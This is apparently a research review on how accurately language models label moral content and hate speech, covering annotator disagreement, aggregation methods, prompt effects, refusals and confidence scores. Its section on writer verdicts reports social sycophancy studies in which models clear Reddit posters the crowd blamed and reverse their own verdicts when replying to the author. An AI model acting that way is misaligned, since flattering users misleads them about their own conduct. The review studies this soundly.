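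Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that the independence assumption can fail badly. In one of their constructed cases, three annotators' individual error rates are known exactly, yet a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label with near certainty. In another, every judge says yes half the time whatever the true label is, but the judges tend to vote together on positive cases and not on negative ones. A method that uses only individual error rates gets no information from these votes, while one that uses how strongly the judges agree becomes almost perfect as their number grows. The paper is mainly concerned with panels of LLMs, which often share training data and therefore mistakes. Skorski and Landowska avoided shared errors among LLMs by adding one LLM at a time, but the human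 coders' shared errors remain.

Dawid-Skene also can't reliably correct for a biased annotator in a small panel. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs judge whether passages in financial reports met accounting rules, and had people label the cases where the LLMs disagreed. GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" in 95.5% of those cases. Dawid-Skene should have given GPT-4.1 less weight, but it was only as accurate as a majority vote (64.1%) and less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone (73.7%). This was an unusually hard test because it used only cases of disagreement, and the moral corpora have more annotators.

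The inclusive rule is still not a better choice. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study of medical tests, found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimated error rates but is still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. The inclusive rule treats every mark by an imperfect annotator as the truth. The Bayesian figures are therefore probably closer to the LLMs' real error rates than the July ones, but they aren't reliable to within a few percentage points.

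### What the expert checked

Skorski and Landowska also checked their result without using the statistical model. They selected posts in which the LLMs had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and asked an independent expert to judge them. The expert agreed with the LLMs in most cases.

This confirms that annotators miss some moral content, as the experts who rechecked Becker and colleagues' moralization corpus had already found. It can't show that LLMs miss less, because the sample included only posts that the LLM had labeled as moral and most annotators had not. This excluded any post where the annotators had noticed moral content, such as an appeal to loyalty, and the LLM had missed it. A majority of hand-picked cases also doesn't give an FPR. A fair comparison would need disagreements of both kinds and an expert who didn't know which label came from the LLM.

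The published examples also leave room for doubt. One is a Reddit comment telling someone to call the police about a stolen cat. No annotator marked it as moral, but Sonnet 4 flagged it for care, fairness and authority, the last because the writer appeals to the police to restore order. Another comment calls a therapist's breach of trust "immoral and extremely disrespectful". The annotators seem to have missed moral content there, but Sonnet 4 flagged all five foundations. It included sanctity on the grounds that therapeutic confidentiality is sacred. An expert could agree that the comment is moral and still reject two or three of the five labels.

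### A comparison in which the LLM has no vote

Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, avoided the circularity in a simpler way. They set aside one annotator's labels from the Reddit corpus, built reference labels from the remaining annotators, and scored both that annotator and several LLMs against the reference labels, which neither the annotator nor the LLMs had influenced. They repeated this for each of the six people who had labelled comments about everyday life.

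The best LLM was GPT-4, which first classified each comment as moral or not, then labeled the foundations expressed in the moral ones. On the first task, it had a higher F1 than four of the six annotators. On the second, its average F1, weighted by the number of comments, was 0.66, compared with 0.59 for the annotators.

Bulla and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the best annotator for each foundation. Overall, GPT-4 missed 16% of the labels and the annotators missed 29%, but GPT-4's precision was lower, at 63% against 73%. For loyalty, GPT-4 found 72% of the comments and the best annotator found 50%, but GPT-4's precision was 27% against the annotator's 47%. As in the Bayesian study, the LLM found more moral content but was wrong more often when it applied a label. This comparison used a different LLM and a method without the Bayesian study's flaw. Some of the figures are based on very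 few comments, though. Every recall score for authority is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that only about four comments expressed it.

The comments were also easier than most. Bulla and colleagues left out the comments on French politics, because annotators agreed too little on them. They also dropped comments that only one person had labelled, that annotators were unsure about, or that had been marked both as non-moral and as expressing a foundation. This left 5,594 of the corpus's 17,886 comments. Skorski and Landowska object that the filtering removes the subtle cases. They are right that this matters here, because a labeller is especially likely to miss moral content when some readers see a moral appeal and others see none.

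Calling the reference a majority vote is also slightly misleading. A label counted if at least half of the remaining annotators had chosen it, so when only two remained, one was enough. Some labels therefore followed the inclusive rule.

Bulla and colleagues offer an explanation of how an LLM can beat people at recognising human values. The reference labels combine several people's judgments, and GPT-4's answers may be closer to that combination than one person's are. Combining judgments cancels out many individual habits, such as that of one of the six annotators, who rarely marked anything as moral. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 can outperform individuals without detecting anything that readers as a group overlook.

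### When disagreement is not error

All these error rates assume that each text either expresses a foundation or doesn't. Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021), who built the news corpus, doubt this in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*. They think it unlikely that there is one correct answer to whether a word is moral or which foundation it belongs to, because people weigh the foundations differently. They therefore recruited a large, politically varied crowd, and they consider a single person's annotation of little use except as part of the total. Calculating how much each annotator "missed" uses the data for something they were not collected to measure.

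Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, write that researchers in language processing have come to see disagreement as an essential feature of subjective tasks. For moral foundations and human values, they compare how uncertain a classifier is about a text with how much annotators disagree about it. A classifier can do well on this test by being uncertain about the texts that divide annotators, but that uncertainty doesn't improve its score when the reference label is a yes or a no.

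Skorski and Landowska present their method as a way to take disagreement seriously, and it does produce probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. But a Dawid-Skene probability is the chance that a text "really" expresses loyalty, not the share of readers who see loyalty in it. The method assumes that everyone who answered otherwise made a mistake. If ten annotators with the error rates from the example split five to five, the probability is 99.8%, because five annotators that cautious are very unlikely to all mark loyalty by accident. The method therefore counts the five who saw no loyalty as having missed it.

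If a language model flags a veiled threat that half of the readers fail to notice, it is right to conclude that the model missed less than they did. That conclusion is much less convincing for the "reprehensible" remark about abortion in Hoover and colleagues' coding guide, which one reader takes as fairness and another as sanctity. A model that gives the remark both labels would partly agree with each reader. It may have found what they missed or flagged one foundation too many, depending on what the writer meant, and more annotators wouldn't reveal that.

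## Which moral texts do language models over-flag, and which do they miss?

Language models tend to over-flag texts that use moral vocabulary or name a sensitive group but take no moral position. They tend to miss implicit moral appeals. The Moralization Corpus provides the most detailed evidence because it sorts the models' errors by cause as well as counting them.

### Moral words without a demand

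Becker and colleagues collected 11,503 short German passages from parliamentary debates, commentaries, letters to the editor, interviews, court reports, Wikipedia discussions and non-fiction books. Each passage contains at least one word from a list of 3,000 that can indicate morality, such as "freedom" or "guilt". Annotators labelled a passage as a moralization only if it used a moral value to support a demand. Even the negative passages therefore contain words that could mislead a labeller, so a model's false positive rate should be higher here than on ordinary text. The corpus can't show how often models miss moralizations that use none of the listed words.

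Five annotators and five LLMs, each with seven different prompts, labelled 150 of the test passages. They differed widely in how many they called moralizations:

| Labeller | Share labelled as moralizations |
|---|---|
| Two student assistants | 23% to 24% |
| Three experts from the project (average) | 38% |
| Reference labels | 49% |
| Five LLMs with seven prompts (average) | 59% |

The students had worked on the project for a few months and the experts for more than a year. Becker and colleagues suggest that the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than their definition, which people learn to apply with practice. The reference labels come from a slower procedure, in which an expert settled disagreements and three experts rechecked the passages labeled as not moralizing. Even the experts must have missed at least 22% of the reference moralizations, because they flagged too few passages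 to have caught more. By the same arithmetic, the models' average false positive rate on these passages must be at least 20%.

Two research assistants sorted the models' errors without knowing which model had made them. An error here was any answer that differed from the majority vote of the five annotators. These annotators were stricter than the reference labels, which partly explains why the models made 729 false positives and only 85 false negatives.

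Many of the false positives came from moral words in neutral passages. In one example, a history book describes the seventy million dead of the two world wars and the recklessness of the politicians responsible. The passage contains a condemnation of the politicians but no demand, so it is not a moralization. A labeller looking for moral foundations could reasonably mark it as care.

Other false positives came from missing context. One excerpt mentions an award ceremony meant to bring the fate of an endangered people before "the conscience of humanity", but it is too short to show whether the writer wants anything done. The rest were borderline. In one, a member of parliament says that the idea of sustainability came from foresters pursuing profit, and that ecology and economy can go well together. This could be an argument for a policy or an observation.

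In 12 of the 150 passages, at least 80% of the models' answers contradicted at least four of the five annotators. The assistants classed ten of the 12 as borderline. One of the 12 is a letter that argues most accused people need an oral hearing and calls the reading of the indictment an "undignified ritual". Of the 35 model answers, 33 labeled it a moralization, but four of the five annotators disagreed. The letter contains both a demand and a moral criticism, so it is hard to say that the models were wrong.

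In 51 of the 85 false negatives, the model failed to recognise a demand, and in 43 of those the demand was implicit. For example, one writer in the corpus points out that women still earn less than men although the German constitution guarantees equality, but leaves the reader to infer the demand that employers pay women equally. Models also missed irony, negated demands (such as a claim that there is no need to make amends), and links between a value and a demand several sentences apart.

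Becker and colleagues conclude that models depend on surface cues more than people do. They found at least five moral words in 28 of the 31 passages that models and people agreed were moralizations, but in only 9 of the 36 that both agreed were not. Since models and people gave the same answers on these passages, the counts show which passages are easy for both, not that models depend more on moral words. The false positives on neutral passages are better evidence that they do.

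### What the longer prompts changed

The basic prompt gave minimal instructions. A detailed prompt defined a moralization and instructed the model to look for values, demands and the link between them before deciding. A third added ten examples, and a fourth followed the annotators' manual. The remaining three also required an explanation, which did not consistently help.

Becker and colleagues report that detailed prompts raised precision and lowered recall, while examples did the opposite. Their published scores are macro-averages over moralizations and other passages, so the published "recall" is balanced accuracy, which can rise even when recall for moralizations falls. That is why the scores for Cohere's Command A seem to contradict the first claim. With the detailed prompt, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.76, and its published recall also rose, from 0.67 to 0.79. Combining balanced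 accuracy with accuracy and precision gives the prevalence and both error rates. The table shows the resulting FPR and then the FNR, in percent.

| Model | Basic | Detailed | Detailed, ten examples | Annotators' manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88 / 0 | 43 / 7 | 45 / 5 | 64 / 2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 68 / 3 | 39 / 12 | 53 / 6 | 44 / 10 |
| Command A | 64 / 3 | 19 / 24 | 26 / 19 | 24 / 18 |
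| GPT-5 mini | 55 / 3 | 23 / 25 | 23 / 25 | 31 / 12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51 / 6 | 5 / 60 | 25 / 21 | 22 / 25 |

The claim about detailed prompts is correct for all five models. For moralizations alone, Command A's precision rose from 40% to 64% while its recall fell from 97% to 76%. Adding examples raised recall for every model except GPT-5 mini, whose recall hardly changed. The effect was largest for Llama, which missed 60% of the moralizations with the detailed prompt and 21% with examples added. However, the prompt based on the manual gave every model a higher false positive rate than the shorter detailed prompt did, so more detail doesn't always reduce false positives.

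The false positive rates in this table may be too high. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 1,728 passages, 31% of them moralizations, but the final test set has 1,584 passages, 45% of them moralizations. Becker and colleagues may therefore have scored the models against an earlier version of the labels. If that version lacked some of the moralization labels the experts added when they rechecked the negatives, some of the "false positives" are correct flags.

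Over-flagging also matters more in genres where moralizations are rare. Moralizations make up 36% of the passages from parliamentary debates but only 5.5% of those from non-fiction books. If Command A's error rates in both genres matched those in the "Detailed" column, about 70% of its flags would be correct in the debates and about 19% in the books.

### Harmless sentences about sensitive groups

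Hate speech labellers make a similar mistake when a harmless sentence names a group that is often attacked. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested three models, all now obsolete, on implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility without hateful words. On two of three datasets, Llama-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b usually had much higher recall than precision, so they flagged more sentences than were hateful. Mixtral's gap on one dataset was 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. One of the harmless sentences was a news headline, "vandals target black women Maryland home".

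The models over-flagged much less on the third dataset. Its harmless sentences may mention a sensitive group or a sensitive topic, but not both, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the combination leads models to over-flag. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. GPT-3.5 did not over-flag on any of the datasets, so even in 2024 the problem did not affect every LLM.

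GPT-5 mini, a newer model, still over-flags harmless texts more often than it misses hateful ones. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had it label about 7,800 human-labelled texts that chatbots had written about different identity groups. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Given the class sizes in the original dataset, the FPR is about 18% and the FNR about 8%. GPT-5 mini disagreed with the human labels most often on texts from OPT, a small older model, where 29% of its labels differed. OPT's texts also had the most disagreements in a new set that the team generated, mostly because GPT-5 mini labelled harmless texts as hate. Small models sometimes wrote nonsense, and prompts designed to bypass their safety rules often led to profanity, which a labeller can mistake for hate.

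GPT-5 mini's F1 also varied by target group, from 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for Black people to 0.96 for Christians. F1 falls when hate is rarer, so some of this spread could come from differences in how many of each group's texts were hateful. But in the newly generated texts, that share ranged only from 38% to 53%. If FPR and FNR were the same for every group, that range would produce F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.88. If the original texts were similarly balanced, GPT-5 mini's error rates must differ between groups.

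The human labels may cause some of that difference. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) analysed 135,556 labels from 8,472 people. It compared annotators who shared a characteristic, such as a religion or political leaning, with other annotators who had labelled the same posts. Annotators' characteristics affected their labels in ways that depended on the group under attack. LLMs told to answer as people with these characteristics were also biased, but in different ways. A gap in measured error rates between target groups can therefore come from the model, the annotators or both.

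The supposed speaker can affect the label, as can the target. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, either stating it or implying it through dialect. Four LLMs then flipped some of their answers between hateful and not hateful, and the flip rate varied by ethnicity.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

Researchers can test whether the target group itself changes a system's answer by keeping the rest of the sentence constant. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) did this in *Model-Dependent Moderation* with more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each of the 958,500 hostile sentences combines "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call for exclusion or violence. Every group appears with the same phrases. The other sentences are positive or neutral.

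Fasching and Lelkes gave the sentences to four general LLMs, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Scores were highest for sentences about sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) and gender (0.77), and lower for those about education (0.56) and interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.50). The systems also ranked groups differently:

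| System | Score for "woke people" | Score for Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's moderation service scored hostile sentences about Christians nearly twice as high as the same sentences about "woke people". OpenAI's GPT-4o treated the two groups much more similarly.

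The share of hostile sentences a system misses depends on its threshold, so a mean score of 0.57 doesn't imply that it misses 43% of them. OpenAI's moderation service appears to flag any sentence that scores above 0.40, while Mistral's flags only those above 0.629. The LLMs rated each sentence from 1 to 10 and gave a separate yes or no, and Fasching and Lelkes estimated the rating at which each LLM's answer usually changed to yes. GPT-4o and Claude said yes at lower ratings than DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large did, so they would let through less than you would expect from their low average scores. The rating at which answers changed also varied by group, and for one slur against Black people, both models said yes at almost any rating.

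A low score for some groups may also not be a mistake. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as disparaging people for protected characteristics such as race or gender. By that definition, a hostile sentence about animal rights activists may be offensive without being hate speech. Some of the phrases are mild, such as the claim that some members of a group are too sensitive. The dataset labels all of them hateful, and no human annotators checked those labels. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the two researchers are now comparing the systems with people's judgments.

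The positive sentences are a clearer test of over-flagging. Most systems gave the ones without slurs an average score below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service gave average scores above 0.1 even to praise for blind people, Republicans and white-collar workers. It scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's service scored the same praise at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high score as a false positive, although a platform that bans praise of hate groups would want to flag such sentences.

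Slurs raise the same problem. When a sentence used a slur for Black people but called them great people, Claude scored it between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the slur, and OpenAI's moderation service scored it between 0.02 and 0.14. A researcher has to decide whether the slur alone makes the sentence hateful before counting Claude's high scores as over-flagging or OpenAI's low scores as missed hate speech.

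### Safety training can push either way

Developers train chatbots not to produce offensive or harmful text. This training could make a model more likely to label harmless sentences as hateful, as Zhang and colleagues suspected, but it could also make a model less likely to label a writer as taking a side. Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, looked for the second effect in posts about the war between Russia and Ukraine on the Chinese platform Weibo. In earlier work, they had asked GPT-3.5 to label posts as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. It labeled most of them neutral, while experts found that most were pro-Russian.

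Rogers and Zhang then gave the same task to four other models. They already knew how cautious these models were from an earlier test with prompts that invite stereotypes, such as "why are older men". In that test, Llama-2 refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. Ranking the models by how many posts they labelled neutral gave the same order.

This is weak evidence that safety training caused the neutral labels. Four models would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24, and the differences in neutral labels were small. Falcon, which often completed the offensive stereotypes, also called most posts neutral, so there must be another cause, possibly the prompt. The prompt defined neutral posts as factual updates that assign no blame, and many of the disputed posts read that way. For instance, one post reported that Hungary would not support sanctions on Russian nuclear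 energy, and the experts labelled it pro-Russian. The experts also produced their labels by correcting GPT-3.5's, so those labels are not an independent reference.

Llama-2 over-flagged hate speech in one of the two studies and labeled more posts neutral than any other model in the other. If safety training caused both results, its effect must depend on the question, because the cautious answer was "hateful" in one task and "neutral" in the other. Neither study compared the same model before and after safety training, which would be the most direct way to test whether the training was the cause.

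### When the model refuses to answer

Safety measures can also stop a model from labelling a text at all. In additional experiments, Skorski and Landowska found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of their Twitter data for abusive or sexual language. One rejected tweet called Black protesters "thugs", claimed that Marxists controlled them and demanded that they be jailed without bail. The tweet is racist, but it also makes a moral appeal, probably to authority. Filtering out such tweets removes some of the moral content researchers want to count. For the models in Skorski and Landowska's published comparison, moderation affected less than 1% of the data.

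Refusals can change the FNR considerably, depending on how the researcher treats them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 tweets have moral content and a model refuses to label 100 tweets, 60 of them moral. Among the tweets it does label, it misses 20% of the moral ones and flags 10% of the non-moral ones as moral.

| Treatment of the 100 refusals | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 20% | 10% |
| Count them as "no" | 36% | 9% |
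| Count them as "yes" | 16% | 15% |

Dropping the refusals gives the model a much lower false negative rate than counting them as "no", because the rate then covers only the tweets it labeled. It also lowers the share of moral tweets in the collection from 30% to 27%. Counting refusals as "yes" would make sense if a filter mostly blocked moral texts, but here it adds 40 false positives. Whichever rule researchers choose, readers need to know how many texts the model refused to label and how many of those were moral.

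The same choice arises when a labeller gives an unexpected answer. GPT-5 mini labelled 29 of the hateful texts in the HateBench data "not applicable", an answer meant for replies in which a chatbot declines a request. Becker, Jongen and colleagues count these as misses and report a recall of 91.8%. Excluding them would raise it to 92.5%. The effect is larger if a model refuses a whole category of text. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so Fasching and Lelkes advise caution in interpreting its results.

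### Verdicts on the writer

LLMs often miss wrongdoing when asked whether a writer behaved badly, which is a different task from judging whether a text has moral content. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a conflict and other users decide whether they were at fault. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight LLMs 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 whose top comment did not. On average, the models failed to find the poster at fault in 42% of the posts where the top comment did (the FNR, with "at fault" as the positive class), and the rate ranged from 18% to 65% across models. For example, GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up of a writer whom the forum had blamed for leaving bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins.

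For free-text answers, the researchers counted any acknowledgement of wrongdoing as a verdict of "at fault", so the models' real false negative rate may be higher. But the top comment is an uncertain reference. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a study of more than seven million verdicts from the forum, cites earlier work showing that people often disagree about such dilemmas, so some of the 42% may be reasonable disagreement with the top comment.

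Comparing a model's verdicts with each other avoids this problem, because the crowd's verdict plays no part. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models first judged each post independently and then answered the poster directly. Claude changed its verdict least often, but it still cleared the poster in 27.7% of the cases where it had first found fault, and it never changed a verdict in the other direction. A researcher who wants to label whether posters are at fault should therefore ask for an independent judgment of the post, not a reply to its author.

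Researchers often blame this leniency on preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on three small open models with released versions from every training stage. They measured how often each version reassured users, avoided direct advice or accepted a questionable premise. The average was between 41% and 53% after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and rose to between 75% and 84% after the models trained on example conversations. Preference training then raised it by four points in one model and lowered it slightly in the other two. The average excludes the models' verdicts, so it shows when the models became more accommodating in general, but not when they began to clear people whom the forum had blamed.

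## Can a prompt or a score move a language model's operating point?

Both a prompt and a score can move a language model's operating point. A new prompt can make the model more likely to label any text as moral, better at telling moral texts from others, or both, but researchers can't easily predict how much the error rates will change. A graded score gives them more control, because each threshold on the score sets another operating point.

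### Saying yes more often, or judging better

Skórski and Landowska had each LLM in their July 2025 comparison label the texts twice, once with a simple prompt and once with a longer one that included instructions meant to raise recall. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged whether Reddit comments express any moral foundation, the longer prompt cut its false negative rate from 18.4% to 1.7% but raised its false positive rate from 37.4% to 79.3%. About 57% of these comments count as moral, so in 1,000 comments, Sonnet with the longer prompt would find 560 of the 570 moral ones instead of 465, and wrongly flag 341 of the other 430 instead of 161.

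Sonnet separated moral comments from the rest about as well as before (sensitivity, d', went from 1.22 to 1.30) but applied the label far more often (the criterion, c, fell from −0.29 to −1.47), as it did with the same label on tweets.

When GPT-4o-mini labelled tweets for sanctity, the longer prompt lowered both its FPR (from 9.7% to 3.0%) and its FNR (from 83.9% to 77.6%). A change of threshold alone can't lower both, so the prompt must have made the model better at recognising sanctity, whatever the shape of its ROC curve. Its d' rose from 0.31 to 1.12, and its bias against answering yes grew slightly (c rose from 1.14 to 1.32).

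The next table gives averages for tweets over the five foundations, calculated from the published error rates. It leaves out Reddit because the published Reddit results for o4-mini with the longer prompt are identical to Haiku 3.5's, apparently by mistake.

| Model | d', simple prompt | d', longer prompt | c, simple prompt | c, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
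| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| o4-mini | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The longer prompt moved only the criterion for the two Sonnet models, but for GPT-4o-mini it doubled sensitivity and left the criterion about the same. With the longer prompt, all five models had a d' of roughly 1, so it may have given the weaker models information that the Sonnet models didn't need, such as what sanctity covers. This is a guess, because Skórski and Landowska don't print either prompt. Small differences in d' also mean little here, since the calculation assumes equally wide bell curves.

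A d' of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76. DeBERTa trained on the corpus averaged an AUC of 0.89 on the same tweets, so better prompting did not close the gap.

### Do language models inherently under-detect moral content?

Skórski and Landowska conclude that they do, for two reasons. The models found less moral content when the researchers removed the recall-raising instructions from the longer prompt. Even with the longer prompt, they report, the models assigned fewer foundations per text than the reference labels contain.

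The published error rates contradict the second point for some models. Together with precision, they give the average number of foundations each model assigned to a text:

| Source of the labels | Reddit comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 0.97 | 1.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, simple prompt | 1.08 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, longer prompt | 2.04 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 0.71 | 1.03 |
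| GPT-4o-mini, longer prompt | 0.68 | 0.89 |

GPT-4o-mini fits the description. Sonnet 3.7 assigned slightly more foundations to Reddit comments than the labels contain, and the longer prompt raised its total to twice the number in the labels.

The experiment with removed instructions is also weak evidence that the models inherently under-detect, because it shows only that the instructions worked. If the longer prompt had called for strict labeling, removing that instruction would probably have raised recall, and the same reasoning would imply that the models inherently over-detect. There is no neutral prompt that reveals a model's true criterion. The reference labels also follow the inclusive rule, and a model can't be expected to apply such a lenient standard unless the prompt specifies it.

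Skorski and Landowska's later true-or-false prompt, used in *Beyond Human Judgment*, doesn't tell the model to lean towards yes, yet Sonnet 4 flagged more Reddit comments for loyalty with it than with the simple July prompt. On the Moralization Corpus, detailed instructions made all five models stricter, so longer prompts don't always make models more lenient.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. GPT-4o-mini missed more than 70% of the texts about loyalty and sanctity with both prompts and on both corpora, so a longer prompt alone did not correct its tendency to leave out these labels.

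### Other ways to shift the answers

The form of a question can move the criterion as much as its content can. Zhang and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7b whether social media posts were hate speech, and half of them were. With a plain yes-or-no question, their precision and recall figures imply an FPR of 70% and an FNR of 1.5%. When the prompt also asked which person or group the post targeted, the FPR fell to 21% and the FNR rose to 17%. Again d' changed little (1.64 to 1.78), while c moved a long way, from −1.35 to −0.08, this time towards flagging fewer posts.

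A researcher might instead tell the model how common the label is. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tried this on another task, in which six open models judged whether a person or an AI wrote German texts. Telling the models that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, moved the criterion by 1.19 on average. It moved d' by only 0.14, in no consistent direction.

However, the size of the shift was unpredictable. An ideal judge who believed the statement would shift the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) by the same amount for every text. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. In one assistant, naming the human share first roughly halved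 the shift.

Laubrock also found a problem that changing the threshold cannot fix. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the human and AI texts well, but the models' own answers were often near chance or below it. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average but changed the models' representation of the text little. On a different task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training improved the answers of several models. In both cases, it changed how the models use their internal representations to answer. If this also happens with moral text, a model may miss an appeal that is clearly represented in its activations.

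A model may also seem reluctant to say yes because it favours the word "no". In their study of when models should act, Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using a tool would be a mistake. In four of 16 models, the apparent caution came almost entirely from this preference. A researcher labelling loyalty could run the same check by asking whether a text is free of appeals to loyalty.

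Users of open models can move the criterion without changing the prompt by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. When Dong and colleagues did this to a Mistral model that tended not to call a tool, the share of cases in which it called the tool rose from 37% to 55%, and the criterion c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy dropped by three percentage points.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, is a poor way to move the operating point. Cacioli expected it to move only the criterion when models answered trivia questions, but it changed sensitivity as well. For yes-or-no labels, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 turns a 10% chance of yes into 25%, and a 90% chance into 75%. The model then flags more of the texts that had a low chance of yes and fewer of those that had a high chance, which pushes both error rates towards 50%.

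### Three ways to get a score

An LLM writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. If the prompt requires a one-word answer, the researcher can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and divide the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two. A comment with 30% on "yes" and 60% on "no" scores 0.33. The researcher can then label every comment above a threshold score as "yes", and lowering that threshold step by step gives a complete ROC curve.

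The probability of yes is spread over several tokens, so *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), a study of hate speech, adds up the probabilities of a list of tokens, which for one Llama model includes "Yes", "yes", "YES" and the German "ja". Laubrock asked each question with the two answers in both orders and averaged the scores, because the order alone moved the criterion by 0.78 on average. He also excluded conditions from his main comparisons if the model put less than 30% of its probability on the two permitted answers, since a ratio of two tiny probabilities is weak evidence of what the model would have written.

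For models that reason before they answer, Laubrock supplied an empty reasoning section so that the next word was the answer. The scores therefore describe these models without their reasoning, and the models may judge differently when they reason, which is how a researcher would normally use them.

Some commercial services don't reveal token probabilities at all. That leaves methods that need only the text of the answer.

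**Repeated sampling** means putting the same question to the model several times and using the share of yes answers as the score. Four samples give only five possible scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These are too coarse to separate texts that the model nearly always rejects. If the chance of a yes is 2%, all four samples will be "no" 92% of the time, so most such texts will tie with texts whose chance is 0.1%. A researcher who wants a very lenient threshold for a rare foundation can't separate the 2% texts from the 0.1% texts without many more samples, and each sample requires another call to the model.

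**Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for an answer and a percentage confidence in it. "Yes, 80%" becomes a score of 0.8, and "no, 80%" becomes 0.2. This works with any chatbot, but models mostly give a few round numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly.

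With so few values, a user can't make small adjustments. For example, someone might keep only the answers that are reliable enough and hand the rest to a person. Handing over the least confident 23.6% of the film reviews left Qwen with an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available threshold raised accuracy to 98.7% but meant handing over 39.7% of the reviews.

Drawing straight lines between such widely spaced points also inflates the area under a curve. When Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the lines with steps, which show only the thresholds a user can choose, repeated sampling fell from first place among five methods to last. They recovered finer scores from stated confidence by averaging over all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of recording a single number such as "95". This gave at least 630 distinct values per dataset,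 and 98% accuracy now required handing over only 28.1% of the reviews. But the method needs access to token probabilities, and stated confidence was attractive because it avoided that requirement.

### How well the scores work on hateful text

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods in their 2024 tests on implicit hate speech. Token probabilities did best at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-3.5 on one dataset, token probabilities had an AUC of 0.86 on this task, compared with 0.67 for repeated answers and 0.63 for stated confidence. A model that is equally sure of its correct yeses and its correct noes can do well on this measure, so a high AUC here does not show that a score separates hateful posts from harmless ones.

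Each method's scores also stayed within a narrow range however difficult the texts were. Stated confidence was mostly between 70% and 80%, while agreement between repeated answers was usually above 90%. When stating their confidence, the models may have partly imitated the six worked examples in the prompt, which gave confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%.

Newer tests give each text a score. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) asked Llama-3-8B in ten different wordings whether each post was hateful, then averaged the token probabilities. The mean AUC over three datasets was 0.874, compared with 0.672 for BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on one of the datasets and tested on the others. The datasets were easier to classify than ordinary posts because the researchers had removed from two of them many posts that annotators considered offensive but not hateful.

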